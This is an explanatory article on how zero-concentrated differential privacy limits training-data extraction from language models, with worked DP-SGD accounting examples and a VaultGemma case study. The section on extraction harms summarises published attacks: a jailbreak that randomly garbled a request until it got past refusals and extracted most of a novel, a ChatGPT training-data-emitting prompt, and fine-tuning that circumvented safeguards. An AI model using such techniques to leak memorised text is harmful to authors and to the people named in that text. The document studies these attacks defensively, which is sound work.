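# Concentrated differential privacy as a limit on training-data extraction from language models

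## Extraction, differential privacy and training with noise

Training-data extraction means recovering passages of a language model's training text from the trained model. Training adjusts the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, so that it predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text. The model learns mostly general knowledge, such as grammar and common facts, but it also memorizes some specific text and can reproduce a page or a phone number exactly as it appeared in the collection.

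Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how far any single piece of data can change the outcome of a computation. To train a model under such a limit, developers add random noise during training. This reduces accuracy somewhat but lets them state how much any one passage could have affected the model. Zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP) expresses the limit for a whole training run as one number, ρ, from which one can calculate an upper bound on the probability that an attacker recovers a given passage.

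### Extraction and its harms

In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues gave four commercial models the opening words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, asked for an exact continuation, and kept asking for more (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 complied with the plain request, and their replies contained 76.8% and 70.3% of the book nearly word for word. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused at first. After a jailbreak that randomly garbled the instruction until one version got past the refusal, Claude reproduced 95.8% of the book and GPT-4.1 reproduced 4.0%. A novel this famous is an extreme case, and most of the team's experiments on eleven books still in copyright yielded 10% or less.

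Extracting personal data can harm the people the text is about, rather than a copyright holder as in that case, and they may not even know the text exists. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) tested GPT-J-6B, an open model whose training text includes emails from the energy company Enron, by prompting it with email headers whose fields were all blank. Across 5,000 prompts, the model produced an average of 374 different addresses from those emails over three runs. The emails had been public for years, so the addresses were hardly secret, but the prompts gave no hint of them. Subramani (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, found that even a model with only 160 million parameters repeated 2.7% of the tested items of personal information verbatim, and that larger models and longer training made the problem worse.

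Some chatbot leaks do not involve extracting training data. In *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026), the journalist Matt Novak reports that ChatGPT supplied an old phone number of his, apparently from a PDF of a records request he had made in 2016. If ChatGPT found that PDF through a search, the number need not have been in the model's parameters, and no change to training would have prevented the leak.

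Suppose one document in the training text contains a customer's 16-digit card number, and the number occurs nowhere else. The probability that someone with access to the finished model can recover the number depends first on what counts as recovering it.

### Measures of extraction

The standard test is discoverable extraction. A tester takes 100 consecutive tokens from known training text and gives the model the first 50, called the prefix. The model continues by greedy decoding, always picking the most probable next token. The extraction succeeds only if the next 50 tokens match the original exactly.

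This test assumes that the attacker already has half of the passage. A developer checking its own model can easily meet this assumption. It is a strong assumption for an outsider, though sometimes a realistic one. *Training Data Extraction From Pre-trained Language Models* (Ishihara, 2023) mentions news articles where only the beginning is free to read. In the card example, the attacker might know the sentence that leads up to the number.

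Greedy decoding also gives a bare yes or no, while real chatbots usually sample, choosing each token at random according to its probability. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) therefore asks how likely success becomes over several tries. Let p be the probability that one sampled reply is the exact continuation. It is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens, each given everything before it, and a tester with access to those probabilities can compute it in a single pass over the text, without sampling anything. The chance of at least one success in n independent samples is then

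1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each sample has probability p of being an exact copy, an attacker needs n ≥ ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p) samples to have a chance of at least P of getting one or more exact copies. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby* and Meta's Llama 1 13B. The exact continuation of one passage had p = 0.1431, or about one in seven. The greedy continuation differed slightly from the original, so the standard test would have recorded a failure. Yet 20 samples are enough for a 95% chance of at least one exact copy.

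The same formula shows when memorized text is too improbable to extract in practice. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) found passages whose probability was tiny but still far higher than the model gave to comparable text it had never seen. At p = 10⁻²¹, an attacker would need about 3 × 10²¹ samples for a 95% chance of extracting the passage. For *The Da Vinci Code*, the probabilities suggested that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of the book, but only 12.3% could be extracted with 100,000 queries per passage.

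Exact matching misses copies with a word changed. Near-verbatim measures add up the probabilities of all continuations within a set number of edits of the original, usually insertions, deletions or substitutions of single tokens. In the *Gatsby* example, the exact text and two close variants have a combined probability of 0.3579, two and a half times that of the exact text alone. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues found that allowing small edits raised the share of extractable sequences across Wikipedia passages from 1.42% to 2.57% for OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data. A near miss can be just as damaging for a secret as for a book. If a reply gets one digit of the card number wrong, the attacker has at most 144 candidates to try, nine alternatives at each of 16 positions.

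These measures still begin from the true prefix, but other attacks need less. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) distinguishes three starting points for recovering personal data: the text that came just before it in the training data, a related fact such as the owner's name, and a generic request with no target in mind. Only the first requires a piece of the original text. An attacker who starts from a name must still know whom to target, while the blank email headers given to GPT-J required no knowledge of any person. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) had already extracted gigabytes of text from open models without prior knowledge of the training data. They had also found a prompt that made the ChatGPT of that time emit training text at 150 times its usual rate.

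Extraction can also use a description of the content as the prompt instead of the prefix. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three commercial-grade models (trained them a little further on a narrow task) and then prompted them with plot summaries. The models reproduced up to 85–90% of the text of copyrighted books that were not part of the fine-tuning. That percentage counts every matching run of five words or more. In the tests on authors absent from the fine-tuning, about three quarters of the matched text lay in runs of five to nine words, some of which any fluent writer might produce by chance. The long runs are better evidence. Some exceeded 460 words. GPT-4o had produced no run longer than 26 words before fine-tuning, but afterwards runs of 50 words or more covered 68.9% of *Coraline*.

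A model can match a short continuation by luck. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues ran the greedy test on Wikipedia passages from before and after OLMo 2's training cutoff. With ten-token continuations, the model reproduced 7.54% of the passages it had trained on, while their procedure put the rate at 1.84% for passages it could not have seen. About a quarter of the apparent extraction was therefore text the model could have predicted without training on it. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. Longer matches are less likely to be luck, but some short strings are also hard to guess. For example, sixteen random digits take up few tokens, yet general fluency would not lead a model to the right ones.

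### Differential privacy

Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced differential privacy in 2006, for statistics computed from databases. The definition compares neighbouring datasets, which differ in a single record. A record is the unit of data that the guarantee hides, such as one sequence of 1,024 tokens, one document or all the texts of one user.

Let M be a training procedure with some randomness in it. It takes a dataset and returns a model. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible results,

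Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Adding or removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor e^ε, plus δ. The limit applies in both directions because D and D′ are interchangeable. The factor is about 1.1 with ε = 0.1, 2.7 with ε = 1, and almost 3,000 with ε = 8.

The term δ allows for rare outcomes whose probability changes by more than the factor, and it has to be very small. A procedure that publishes each record in full with probability one in a million, and otherwise publishes nothing about it, satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 10⁻⁶. But on a dataset of a million records, it would expose one person on average.

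For the card number, let S be the set of all models that answer a particular prompt with the sixteen digits. If training without the document would produce such a model with probability one in a billion, then training with the document at ε = 1 would produce one with probability at most 2.7 in a billion, plus δ. These probabilities are over the random noise in training. The guarantee therefore describes the training procedure, and one cannot determine from ε how a particular trained model will behave.

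How much the guarantee protects a person depends on what counts as a record. If a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens and somebody's address appears in 40 sequences, the limit for one record guarantees little about the address. Even for a fact that appears only once, differential privacy only limits how much the fact's presence in the training data can raise the probability of a leak. *Masking Private Data in Training Sets*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI on Google's privately trained model VaultGemma, overstates this guarantee when it describes the model as "guaranteed not to remember" private facts that may appear only once.

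### One step of DP-SGD

The usual way to train a neural network with this guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), introduced in 2016. Ordinary training computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing which way to move each parameter to improve the predictions, and then takes a small step in that direction. DP-SGD changes how each record contributes to that step.

1. The program computes a separate gradient gᵢ for each record i in the batch.
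2. It clips each gradient to a fixed length C. A gradient longer than C shrinks to length C and keeps its direction, and a shorter one stays as it is. In a formula, the clipped gradient is gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖), where ‖gᵢ‖ is the length of gᵢ.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients.
4. It adds random noise from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution to every coordinate of the sum, with standard deviation σC. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
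5. It divides the noisy sum by a fixed number, usually the expected batch size, multiplies it by the learning rate, and moves the parameters by the result.

Clipping has to happen record by record. The average gradient over a batch may be small even when one unusual document dominates it, so clipping the average would not limit that document's share.

Suppose a run has C = 1, σ = 50 and 1,000 steps, each of which uses the entire dataset. The document with the card number is unusual, and its gradient might have length 8 at some step. Clipping divides that gradient by 8. Whatever the document contains, it can then shift the sum by at most 1, while the noise in that direction has a standard deviation of 50, so someone who observed only that step would learn almost nothing about the document.

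The model can still learn, because common patterns add up across records while the noise stays the same size. If 100,000 documents each push one parameter the same way by 0.01, the sum moves by 1,000, twenty times the standard deviation of the noise. The noise hides patterns that only a handful of documents share. The method is meant to do this, but it also reduces accuracy, since plenty of useful knowledge is rare. In 2023, Ishihara listed poorer performance and heavier use of computing power and memory as the main obstacles to applying the method to language models.

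The definition of "differ in one record" affects how much the sum in step 3 can change. Under the add/remove convention, D′ is D with one record added or removed, so the sum gains or loses one clipped gradient and changes by at most C. Under the replace-one convention, D′ has a different record in place of one in D, so one clipped gradient replaces another, and the sum can change by as much as 2C if the two point in opposite directions. The noise has standard deviation σC under both conventions. For σ = 50, the largest change in one step is 2% of that standard deviation under add/remove and 4% under replace-one.

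Over the 1,000 steps, ρ comes to 0.2 under add/remove and 0.8 under replace-one, for the same run and the same model. Add/remove limits how well an attacker can tell whether the document was in the training data at all, whereas replace-one applies to telling which of two versions was there, such as the one with the real card number or one with other digits. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so a procedure with δ = 0 that satisfies the definition at ε under add/remove satisfies it at 2ε under replace-one. A published ε or ρ is hard to interpret, and impossible to compare fairly with another, unless the publisher states the convention.

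### Post-processing

Anything computed from the output of a differentially private procedure, without further access to the data, carries the same privacy guarantee. For extraction, this is the most important property of differential privacy.

To prove this, let f be any attack that takes the finished model and returns an answer, and let T be a set of answers, such as all replies that contain the card number. Let S be the set of models for which the attack returns an answer in T. The inequality in the definition holds for every set of models, including S, so it also holds for the attack's answers, with the same ε and δ. If the attack makes random choices, the inequality holds for each possible outcome of those choices, and therefore on average.

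This argument holds however skilled or persistent the attacker is. The attack may involve a million prompts, a jailbreak, direct inspection of the parameters, or further training of the kind that Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues used to get around the models' safeguards. Refusals and filters change a model's output but leave the memorized text in its parameters, so a new attack can bypass them. DP-SGD instead limits what gets into the parameters during training.

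The guarantee still holds if the attacker has outside knowledge, as long as that knowledge does not depend on the record. It does not cover information that reaches the attacker by another route, for example if the chatbot can look up a file containing the card number, or if somebody fine-tunes the model on the same document without noise.

### Membership inference and extraction

The definition most directly limits membership inference, in which an attacker has a text and wants to know whether the model was trained on it. Let S be the set of models for which the attacker answers "yes". The definition then limits the attacker's true positive rate to at most e^ε times the false positive rate, plus δ. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an attacker who answers "yes" for 1% of the texts that were not in the training data can correctly identify at most about 2.7% of the texts that were.

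Extraction attacks try to recover the training text itself. They are often combined with membership inference. In the procedure that Ishihara describes, the attacker generates many candidate texts and then uses membership inference to pick out those that probably come from the training data. Extracting a long or otherwise unpredictable text also shows that it was in the training data, since the model could hardly have produced it otherwise. Failing to extract a text does not show that it was absent, because models do not memorize everything they train on and attacks do not recover everything that models memorize.

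Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026) argue in *Beyond Indistinguishability* that a model can resist membership inference and still be vulnerable to extraction. Differential privacy limits the ratio between an output's probability when a record is in the training data and its probability when the record is left out. Extraction depends on how high the first probability is, regardless of the second. Some email fragments were likely under both the original GPT-2 and a version they had fine-tuned on Enron emails. Fine-tuning added little to the probability of those fragments, so a membership test would detect little, yet the fine-tuned model readily produces them.

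Their objection is sound for text that a model would be likely to produce anyway, such as a stock phrase or a famous passage that many other records quote. It is much weaker for the card number. An attacker with neither the model nor any other clues would guess the sixteen random digits correctly with probability 10⁻¹⁶, which is the baseline κ for this secret. When the baseline is that low, a limit on how much one document can raise the probability also limits the probability itself.

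## How zCDP adds up privacy loss over training steps

In the example run, a single step reveals almost nothing about the document with the card number. But the document takes part in all 1,000 steps, and an observer could combine the little that each step reveals. The calculation that adds up this privacy loss is called an accountant. It requires a measure of each step's loss that still gives a sensible total after 1,000 additions, and ε is a poor choice.

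### Privacy loss

Let D be the dataset with the document and D′ the same dataset without it. Training on D produces some result y, which could be one noisy sum, a finished model or a whole series of models. The privacy loss is the logarithm of how much likelier that result is with the document than without it:

Z = ln( Pr[M(D) = y] / Pr[M(D′) = y] ).

For continuous results, such as model parameters, probability densities replace the probabilities. A loss of 0.69 means the result is twice as likely with the document, and a loss of zero means it is no evidence either way. The loss is negative when the noise makes the result more likely under D′ than under D. Since y depends on the noise, Z is a random variable. Steinke (2022) explains in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* that the distribution of Z captures everything that matters for telling D from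 D′.

Under differential privacy with δ = 0, the privacy loss can never exceed ε. When δ is positive, a mechanism satisfies the definition if the loss exceeds ε with probability at most δ. An (ε, δ) pair therefore describes one point in the tail of the loss distribution. It doesn't specify how large the loss usually is, or how large it can get in the remaining δ of cases.

### Rényi divergence and ρ-zCDP

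Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, proposed to limit the whole distribution at once. They used the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For an order α above 1, the divergence between the results of training on D and on D′ is

D_α(M(D) ‖ M(D′)) = 1/(α − 1) · ln E[e^((α−1)Z)],

where E stands for the average over the noise. The exponential gives large losses extra weight, and the weight grows with α. As α approaches 1, the divergence approaches the average loss. As α goes to infinity, it approaches the largest loss that can occur at all.

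A training procedure M satisfies ρ-zCDP if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every α above 1,

D_α(M(D) ‖ M(D′)) ≤ ρα.

The divergence may be larger at high orders, where rare large losses dominate, but only in proportion to α. This limit rules out some procedures that satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy, such as one that publishes each record in full with probability one in a million. Its privacy loss is infinite whenever it publishes a record, so the divergence is infinite at every order and no finite ρ is large enough. But any procedure that satisfies ε-differential privacy with δ = 0 also satisfies zCDP with ρ = ε²/2.

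The word "concentrated" describes the shape of the loss. Under ρ-zCDP, Z behaves like a Gaussian variable with mean ρ and variance 2ρ, at least in the sense that its upper tail is no heavier than a bound of Gaussian form:

Pr[Z > ρ + λ] ≤ e^(−λ²/(4ρ)) for every λ > 0.

The example run has a total ρ of 0.2, so its privacy loss has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of about 0.63. A loss above 2 means the result is more than seven times as likely with the document as without it. Under the bound, the probability of such a loss is at most 1.7%, and the probability of a loss above 4 is at most about 1.5 in 100 million.

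Dwork and Rothblum (2016) introduced the idea of a concentrated loss in a paper also titled *Concentrated Differential Privacy*. Their definition requires the average loss to be at most μ, and the loss to vary around its own average with tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation τ. Bun and Steinke changed the definition to measure the spread around zero instead of around the average, which is why zCDP has "zero" in its name.

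The change matters because post-processing can break the original definition. Bun and Steinke's counterexample hides a single value, either 1 or −1, by adding Gaussian noise. With a noise standard deviation of 1, the loss has mean 2 and standard deviation 2, so the noisy number satisfies the original definition with μ = τ = 2. The noisy number is then rounded to 1 if it is above 3, −1 if it is below −3, and 0 otherwise. Nearly every report is 0 and carries no information, so the average loss drops to about 0.15. In the 2% of cases where a true 1 still comes out as 1, the loss is about 6.6. That loss is now further from the average because the average has fallen. The rounded report therefore no longer satisfies the definition with μ = τ = 2, even though rounding reveals nothing new about the hidden value.

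In practice this does limited damage, since post-processing can worsen the earlier guarantee by at most a constant factor. But an extraction attack is post-processing, so a convenient bound for limiting extraction is one that still holds afterward without adjustment. The bound given by ρ has this property because Rényi divergence never grows under post-processing.

### The cost of one noisy step

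Gaussian noise fits the definition exactly. For two Gaussian distributions with the same standard deviation s, whose centres lie a distance Δ apart, the Rényi divergence of order α is αΔ²/(2s²). In one step of DP-SGD, adding or removing a record moves the sum of clipped gradients by at most the clipping length C, and the noise has standard deviation σC. One step therefore satisfies zCDP with

ρ = C² / (2σ²C²) = 1/(2σ²).

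The clipping length cancels out, and only the noise multiplier matters. With σ = 50, each step costs 1/5,000, or 0.0002.

It helps to follow the loss itself through one step. Set C = 1, and suppose the document's clipped gradient has the full length of 1. Only the direction of that gradient matters, since the noise in all other directions looks the same with or without the document. An observer who knows every other record can subtract their contributions, which leaves a number y. With the document, y is 1 plus noise, and without it, y is noise alone. The ratio of the two bell curves at y gives

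Z = y/σ² − 1/(2σ²) = y/2,500 − 0.0002.

On average y is 1, so the average loss is 0.0002. The noise moves y by about 50 in either direction, which moves the loss by about 0.02. The evidence from one step therefore typically changes the odds by about 2%, towards the wrong answer almost as often as towards the right one.

These figures use the add/remove convention. Under replace-one, the privacy loss per step is four times as high, 0.0008. This difference can be hard to see in published formulas. *When to spend privacy* (Biccari and Song, 2026) also gives the privacy loss per step as 1/(2σ²), but it uses replace-one neighbours and defines σ relative to 2C. The noise in the example is σ = 25 in that notation, so the formula gives 0.0008.

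### Adding the steps

The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the loss from seeing the results of two steps is Z₁ + Z₂. If the two steps were independent, the averages of the exponentials in the Rényi divergence would multiply, and their logarithms would add.

Training steps are not independent. The second step computes its gradients at the parameters that the first step produced, so Z₂ depends on what happened earlier. The argument still works, because the limit on the second step holds whatever the first one produced. Clipping keeps the document's contribution to length C at any parameter values, and the program draws fresh noise each time. Given any outcome of the first step, the average of e^((α−1)Z₂) is at most e^((α−1)αρ₂). This limit can be multiplied with the one for the first step:

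E[e^((α−1)(Z₁+Z₂))] ≤ e^((α−1)αρ₁) · e^((α−1)αρ₂) = e^((α−1)α(ρ₁+ρ₂)).

Two steps therefore satisfy zCDP with ρ₁ + ρ₂. Repeating the argument gives the total for T steps with the same noise multiplier:

ρ = T/(2σ²).

For 1,000 steps with σ = 50, the total is 1,000/5,000 = 0.2. If each step used a random batch instead of the full dataset, most steps would leave out the document and the true loss would be smaller, but the plain sum doesn't account for this.

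If the amount of noise varies between steps, the total ρ is the sum of 1/(2σₜ²) over all steps t. For example, 500 steps with σ = 40 followed by 500 with σ of about 76 also give a total of 0.2. The order of the steps doesn't change ρ, but it can affect the quality of the model, and Biccari and Song study how best to divide a fixed total among the steps of a run. Choosing the noise levels adds nothing to ρ if the developer does it without looking at the private data, but a choice that depends on that data must be made by a private procedure, whose own ρ is added to the sum.

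Developers often choose the total privacy loss first, then calculate how much noise each step needs. *MAPLE* (2026), a method for generating synthetic data privately, assigns a tenth of its zCDP budget to a description of the private dataset and the rest, ρ, to T rounds of noisy voting. It then sets the noise in each round to σ = √(T/(2ρ)). The same formula applies to training with full batches, so with a fixed budget, four times as many steps require twice as much noise in each.

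### Converting ρ to ε and δ

Most published guarantees use ε and δ, so the last step is usually a conversion. It follows from the tail bound. For a chosen δ, set e^(−λ²/(4ρ)) equal to δ and solve for λ, which gives λ = 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)). The loss then exceeds ρ + λ with probability at most δ, so the procedure satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy with

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

For the example run at δ = 10⁻⁶, ln(1/δ) is 13.8, and

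ε = 0.2 + 2√(0.2 × 13.8) ≈ 3.5.

The formula holds for every δ, so the same run satisfies differential privacy with ε of about 3.2 at δ = 10⁻⁵ and about 4.3 at δ = 10⁻⁹. A published (ε, δ) pair is one point on the curve the formula gives. Under the replace-one convention, ρ is 0.8 and ε is about 7.4 at δ = 10⁻⁶.

The conversion slightly overstates ε. Steinke gives a tighter one that also holds for every procedure with a given ρ, and it lowers ε from 3.5 to about 3.1. He also gives the exact formula for Gaussian noise. For a Gaussian mechanism with ρ = 0.2, the smallest valid ε at δ = 10⁻⁶ is about 2.9.

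### What is lost by summing ε directly

Before these methods existed, the natural approach was to find an (ε, δ) pair for each step and combine the pairs. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016), which introduced DP-SGD in its present form, gives the standard rule for one Gaussian step: ε = √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/σ. To keep the total δ near 10⁻⁶ over 1,000 steps, each step can have δ = 10⁻⁹, which gives an ε of about 0.129 per step.

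Basic composition adds up the ε values and the δ values separately. For the example run, this gives ε of about 129 at δ = 10⁻⁶, which is no meaningful guarantee because e¹²⁹ is about 10⁵⁶.

Advanced composition, which Dwork, Rothblum and Salil Vadhan published in 2010, takes into account that large losses are unlikely to occur at every step. For k steps that each satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy, and an additional failure probability δ′ of one's choice, the total ε is

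√(2k ln(1/δ′)) · ε + kε(e^ε − 1),

and the total δ is kδ + δ′. With δ′ = 10⁻⁶, the example comes to ε of about 39 at δ = 2 × 10⁻⁶. Dwork and Rothblum later halved the second term, and a version in Steinke's chapter replaces it with kε²/2. Both bring the total down to about 30.

| Method for the same 1,000 steps | ε | δ |
|---|---|---|
| Basic composition | 129 | 10⁻⁶ |
| Advanced composition, 2010 | 39 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
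| Advanced composition, sharper versions | 30 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| zCDP with the simple conversion | 3.5 | 10⁻⁶ |
| zCDP with Steinke's sharper conversion | 3.1 | 10⁻⁶ |
| Exact formula for Gaussian noise | 2.9 | 10⁻⁶ |

The run and the model are the same in every row, so the differences come only from the calculation. Most of the looseness in the bound arises before any summing, when a pair replaces each step's loss distribution. In a single step, the loss typically has a magnitude of about 0.02 and almost never reaches 0.129, which is more than six standard deviations out. The pair (0.129, 10⁻⁹) omits the fact that the loss is usually far smaller. A composition theorem for pairs has to hold for every procedure with that pair, including some whose loss is close to 0.129 or −0.129 at every step.

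Basic composition then adds a second error by summing the near-worst cases. Steinke illustrates this with another noise distribution, the Laplace, for which the worst cases can occur together. In his example, the total loss reaches the full sum only if all k noise values are positive, which happens with probability 2⁻ᵏ, or about one in 10³⁰¹ for 1,000 steps.

Advanced composition avoids this second error but cannot undo the first. In Steinke's version of the formula, a value of 0.129 for each step gives a total of 30. Using 0.02 instead, the actual standard deviation of the loss, gives 0.2 + 3.3 = 3.5, exactly the zCDP result. The whole gap between the two totals comes from using a per-step value that is about 6.5 times the actual standard deviation.

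Some of that factor comes from the standard rule, which is a little loose. The exact Gaussian formula for one step would give about 0.10 instead of 0.129. Even then, basic composition would give about 100, and the sharper form of advanced composition about 22. Better theorems for combining pairs exist, but Bun and Steinke point out that computing the best possible total is intractable in general when the pairs differ from step to step, whereas the total ρ is still the sum of the values for each step.

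Abadi and colleagues had also noted that composing directly from a tail bound can be quite loose. They introduced the moments accountant, which tracks averages of exponentials of the privacy loss, the same quantities that appear in the Rényi divergence. In their example, with 10,000 steps on random batches of 1% of the data, it lowered ε from 9.34 to 1.26 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Summing privacy loss in another measure and converting to (ε, δ) only at the end is now common practice, as *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes.

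### Observers who see every intermediate model

The total for the example run covers an observer who sees the noisy result of each of the 1,000 steps, and therefore every version of the model. Biccari and Song prove the same total whether a developer releases all versions or only the last, because discarding the others is post-processing. A developer can therefore publish checkpoints from the run, or have them stolen, without increasing ρ.

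Most developers release only the final model, and for some kinds of training the certified privacy loss of that model can be smaller than the sum over all steps. *An Improved Privacy and Utility Analysis of Differentially Private SGD* (2025) reviews results showing that, for smooth, convex loss functions (here "loss" means the prediction error that training reduces), the certified privacy loss rises at first and then levels off, however long training continues. Convex functions have a single valley, so later steps can gradually erase the trace of earlier ones. *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives* (2026) lists the conditions behind two such analyses, including strong convexity or contractive updates, which never push two nearby models further apart. Language models have non-convex loss functions, so the results for convex losses do not cover them.

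Annamalai (2024) proved in *It's Our Loss* that no guarantee of lower privacy loss from releasing only the final model can hold for all loss functions. He constructed a non-convex loss whose gradients use the previous parameters to measure the evidence that a record was in the training data, then store the running total in the next parameters. The final model therefore reveals as much as all the intermediate models together, and in his tests the measured leakage matched the theoretical limit. Nobody would train a language model this way, so it remains open whether ordinary training leaks less.

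The evidence on that question depends on batch size. In *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2024), hiding the intermediate updates gave no extra protection when batches were large enough relative to the noise. With small batches, the privacy loss levelled off below the accountant's figure but above zero. For a language model, then, a developer can prove a bound of 0.2 for the example run. The final model alone may reveal less, but no smaller bound has been proven.

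### Several models from the same data

Privacy losses from separate training runs on the same data add up. If a developer trains five models on the dataset with the card number, each with fresh noise and ρ = 0.2, the total privacy loss to an attacker with access to all five is ρ = 1. At δ = 10⁻⁶, this converts to ε of about 8.4. Converting each run separately and adding the five ε values of about 3.5 would give about 17.6, so adding the ρ values first and converting once gives a tighter bound.

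The ρ values of separate training runs add even if the runs differ or come from different developers. If two companies train on the same document without knowing of each other, their ρ values add for anyone who can query both models. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), which deals with the 2020 US Census, applies the same rule to published statistics, so the loss of a combined release is the sum of the losses of its parts. A developer who publishes a privately trained model and private statistics about the same texts has to add the losses from both.

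If each record goes into only one of several computations, their combined ρ is the largest individual ρ, not the sum. *Only Pay What You Must Spend* (2026) explains this for a system that answers questions from private documents sorted by topic. For example, two models trained on different halves of the data, each with ρ = 0.2, have a combined ρ of 0.2, because the document with the card number is in only one half. If the same card number also appears in a document in the other half, each document still has its guarantee of 0.2, but the number has less protection.

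## Random batches, and why most training runs use another accountant

The example run computes every step from the whole dataset. This would take far too much computation with trillions of tokens, so developers compute each step from a batch, a small part of the data. If they draw the batches at random, an attacker does not know which steps include the document with the card number, and this uncertainty helps to hide it. Privacy researchers call this effect amplification by sampling. zCDP cannot express it, so developers use a different accountant to compute the guarantee for most privately trained models.

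### What sampling adds

In Poisson sampling, the program includes each record in a step's batch with probability q, independently of all other records. Suppose one step satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy for the records in its batch. Let a be the probability of some outcome when the document is not in the batch. When it is in the batch, the probability is at most e^ε · a + δ. The attacker faces a mixture of the two cases, so the overall probability is at most

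(1 − q) · a + q · (e^ε · a + δ) = (1 + q(e^ε − 1)) · a + qδ.

The sampled step therefore has the smaller parameters ε′ = ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)) and qδ. For small ε, ε′ is about qε. Steinke also proves the other direction and shows that the result is tight. The result requires that records enter the batch independently, or nearly so. If the program tossed one coin per step and used either the entire dataset or nothing, the document would still take part with probability q, but an observer could tell from the other records when it did.

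In a variant of the example run, each step includes 10% of the data on average, and the noise multiplier is 5 instead of 50. The sum of gradients and the noise added to it both shrink to a tenth, so the noise in the average gradient is the same as before, while each step needs a tenth of the computation. Plain zCDP accounting gives ρ = 1/(2 × 25) = 0.02 per step, or 20 for the run, which converts to ε of about 53 at δ = 10⁻⁶. Accounting for the random sampling lowers ε to about 3.6, slightly above the 3.5 of the full-batch run.

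The close match is expected, because Steinke shows that when the privacy loss per step is small, sampling a fraction q of the data multiplies the loss by roughly q², at least for moderate orders α of the Rényi divergence. Here that gives 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, which equals the privacy loss of a full-batch step with σ = 50. No better scaling is possible, so random batches save computation but leave the privacy of the run about the same.

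### Why ρ stays the same

The reason lies in outcomes that practically never happen. As before, an observer who knows all the other records can reduce one step to a single number y. Without the document, y is noise alone. With it, y is still noise alone with probability 1 − q, and 1 plus noise with probability q. The likelihood ratio is

(1 − q) + q · e^((2y−1)/(2σ²)).

In the variant run, an ordinary value such as y = 5 gives a privacy loss of about 0.02, compared with 0.18 if the document were certain to be in the batch, so sampling removes most of the loss. At y = 250, sampling lowers the loss only from 10.0 to 7.7. The reduction of 2.3 is ln(1/q), and sampling never reduces the loss by more than this, however large y is. A value of 250 is fifty standard deviations from zero and will not occur in any real run, but the Rényi divergence at high orders depends almost entirely on such values.

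Dropping the first term of the ratio leaves q times the ratio for a step that certainly includes the document. Putting this into the definition of the Rényi divergence gives a lower bound for the sampled step:

D_α ≥ α/(2σ²) − (α/(α − 1)) · ln(1/q).

If the step satisfied ρ-zCDP, D_α would be at most ρα. Dividing by α then gives

ρ ≥ 1/(2σ²) − ln(1/q)/(α − 1).

This has to hold for every order α, and the last term vanishes as α grows, so ρ must be at least 1/(2σ²), its value without sampling. In the variant run, a single step has a divergence of at least 17.7 at order 1,000, where a ρ of 0.0002 would allow only 0.2.

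Bun, Dwork and colleagues (2018) reached the same conclusion with a simple counting query in *Composable and Versatile Privacy via Truncated CDP*. They noted that concentrated privacy therefore cannot handle the analysis in the original DP-SGD paper, which relied on random batches. zCDP fails here only because its definition covers all orders, including those in the hundreds and thousands, which have no practical use. The best order for converting the variant run to ε at δ = 10⁻⁶ is about 9, where the total divergence is 1.9, compared with 1.8 for the full-batch run.

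### The case of VaultGemma

The discrepancy is enormous for a large model. *VaultGemma* (2025), the technical report on Google's one-billion-parameter model, lists 100,000 training steps, an expected batch of 517,989 sequences, and a noise multiplier of about 0.614. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 at δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, where a record is one sequence of 1,024 tokens.

Under zCDP, each step adds 1/(2 × 0.614²), or about 1.32, to ρ. Over all 100,000 steps, ρ reaches about 132,000, which converts to an ε of about 136,000, too large to be a useful guarantee. This total allows for a sequence appearing in every batch. If the dataset's 13 trillion tokens fill every sequence completely, they make about 12.7 billion sequences, each with about a 1 in 24,500 chance of entering a given batch. The probability that a sequence enters all 100,000 batches is less than 10^−400,000.

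On average, a sequence enters about four batches. If Google had instead gone through the data four times in a fixed order, with the same noise and batch size, every sequence would have taken part in exactly four steps. The other steps would have revealed nothing about it, so ρ would have been 4 × 1.32 = 5.3. That converts to an ε of about 27, or about 25 with the exact formula for Gaussian noise. This guarantee is valid but weak, since e²⁵ is about 70 billion.

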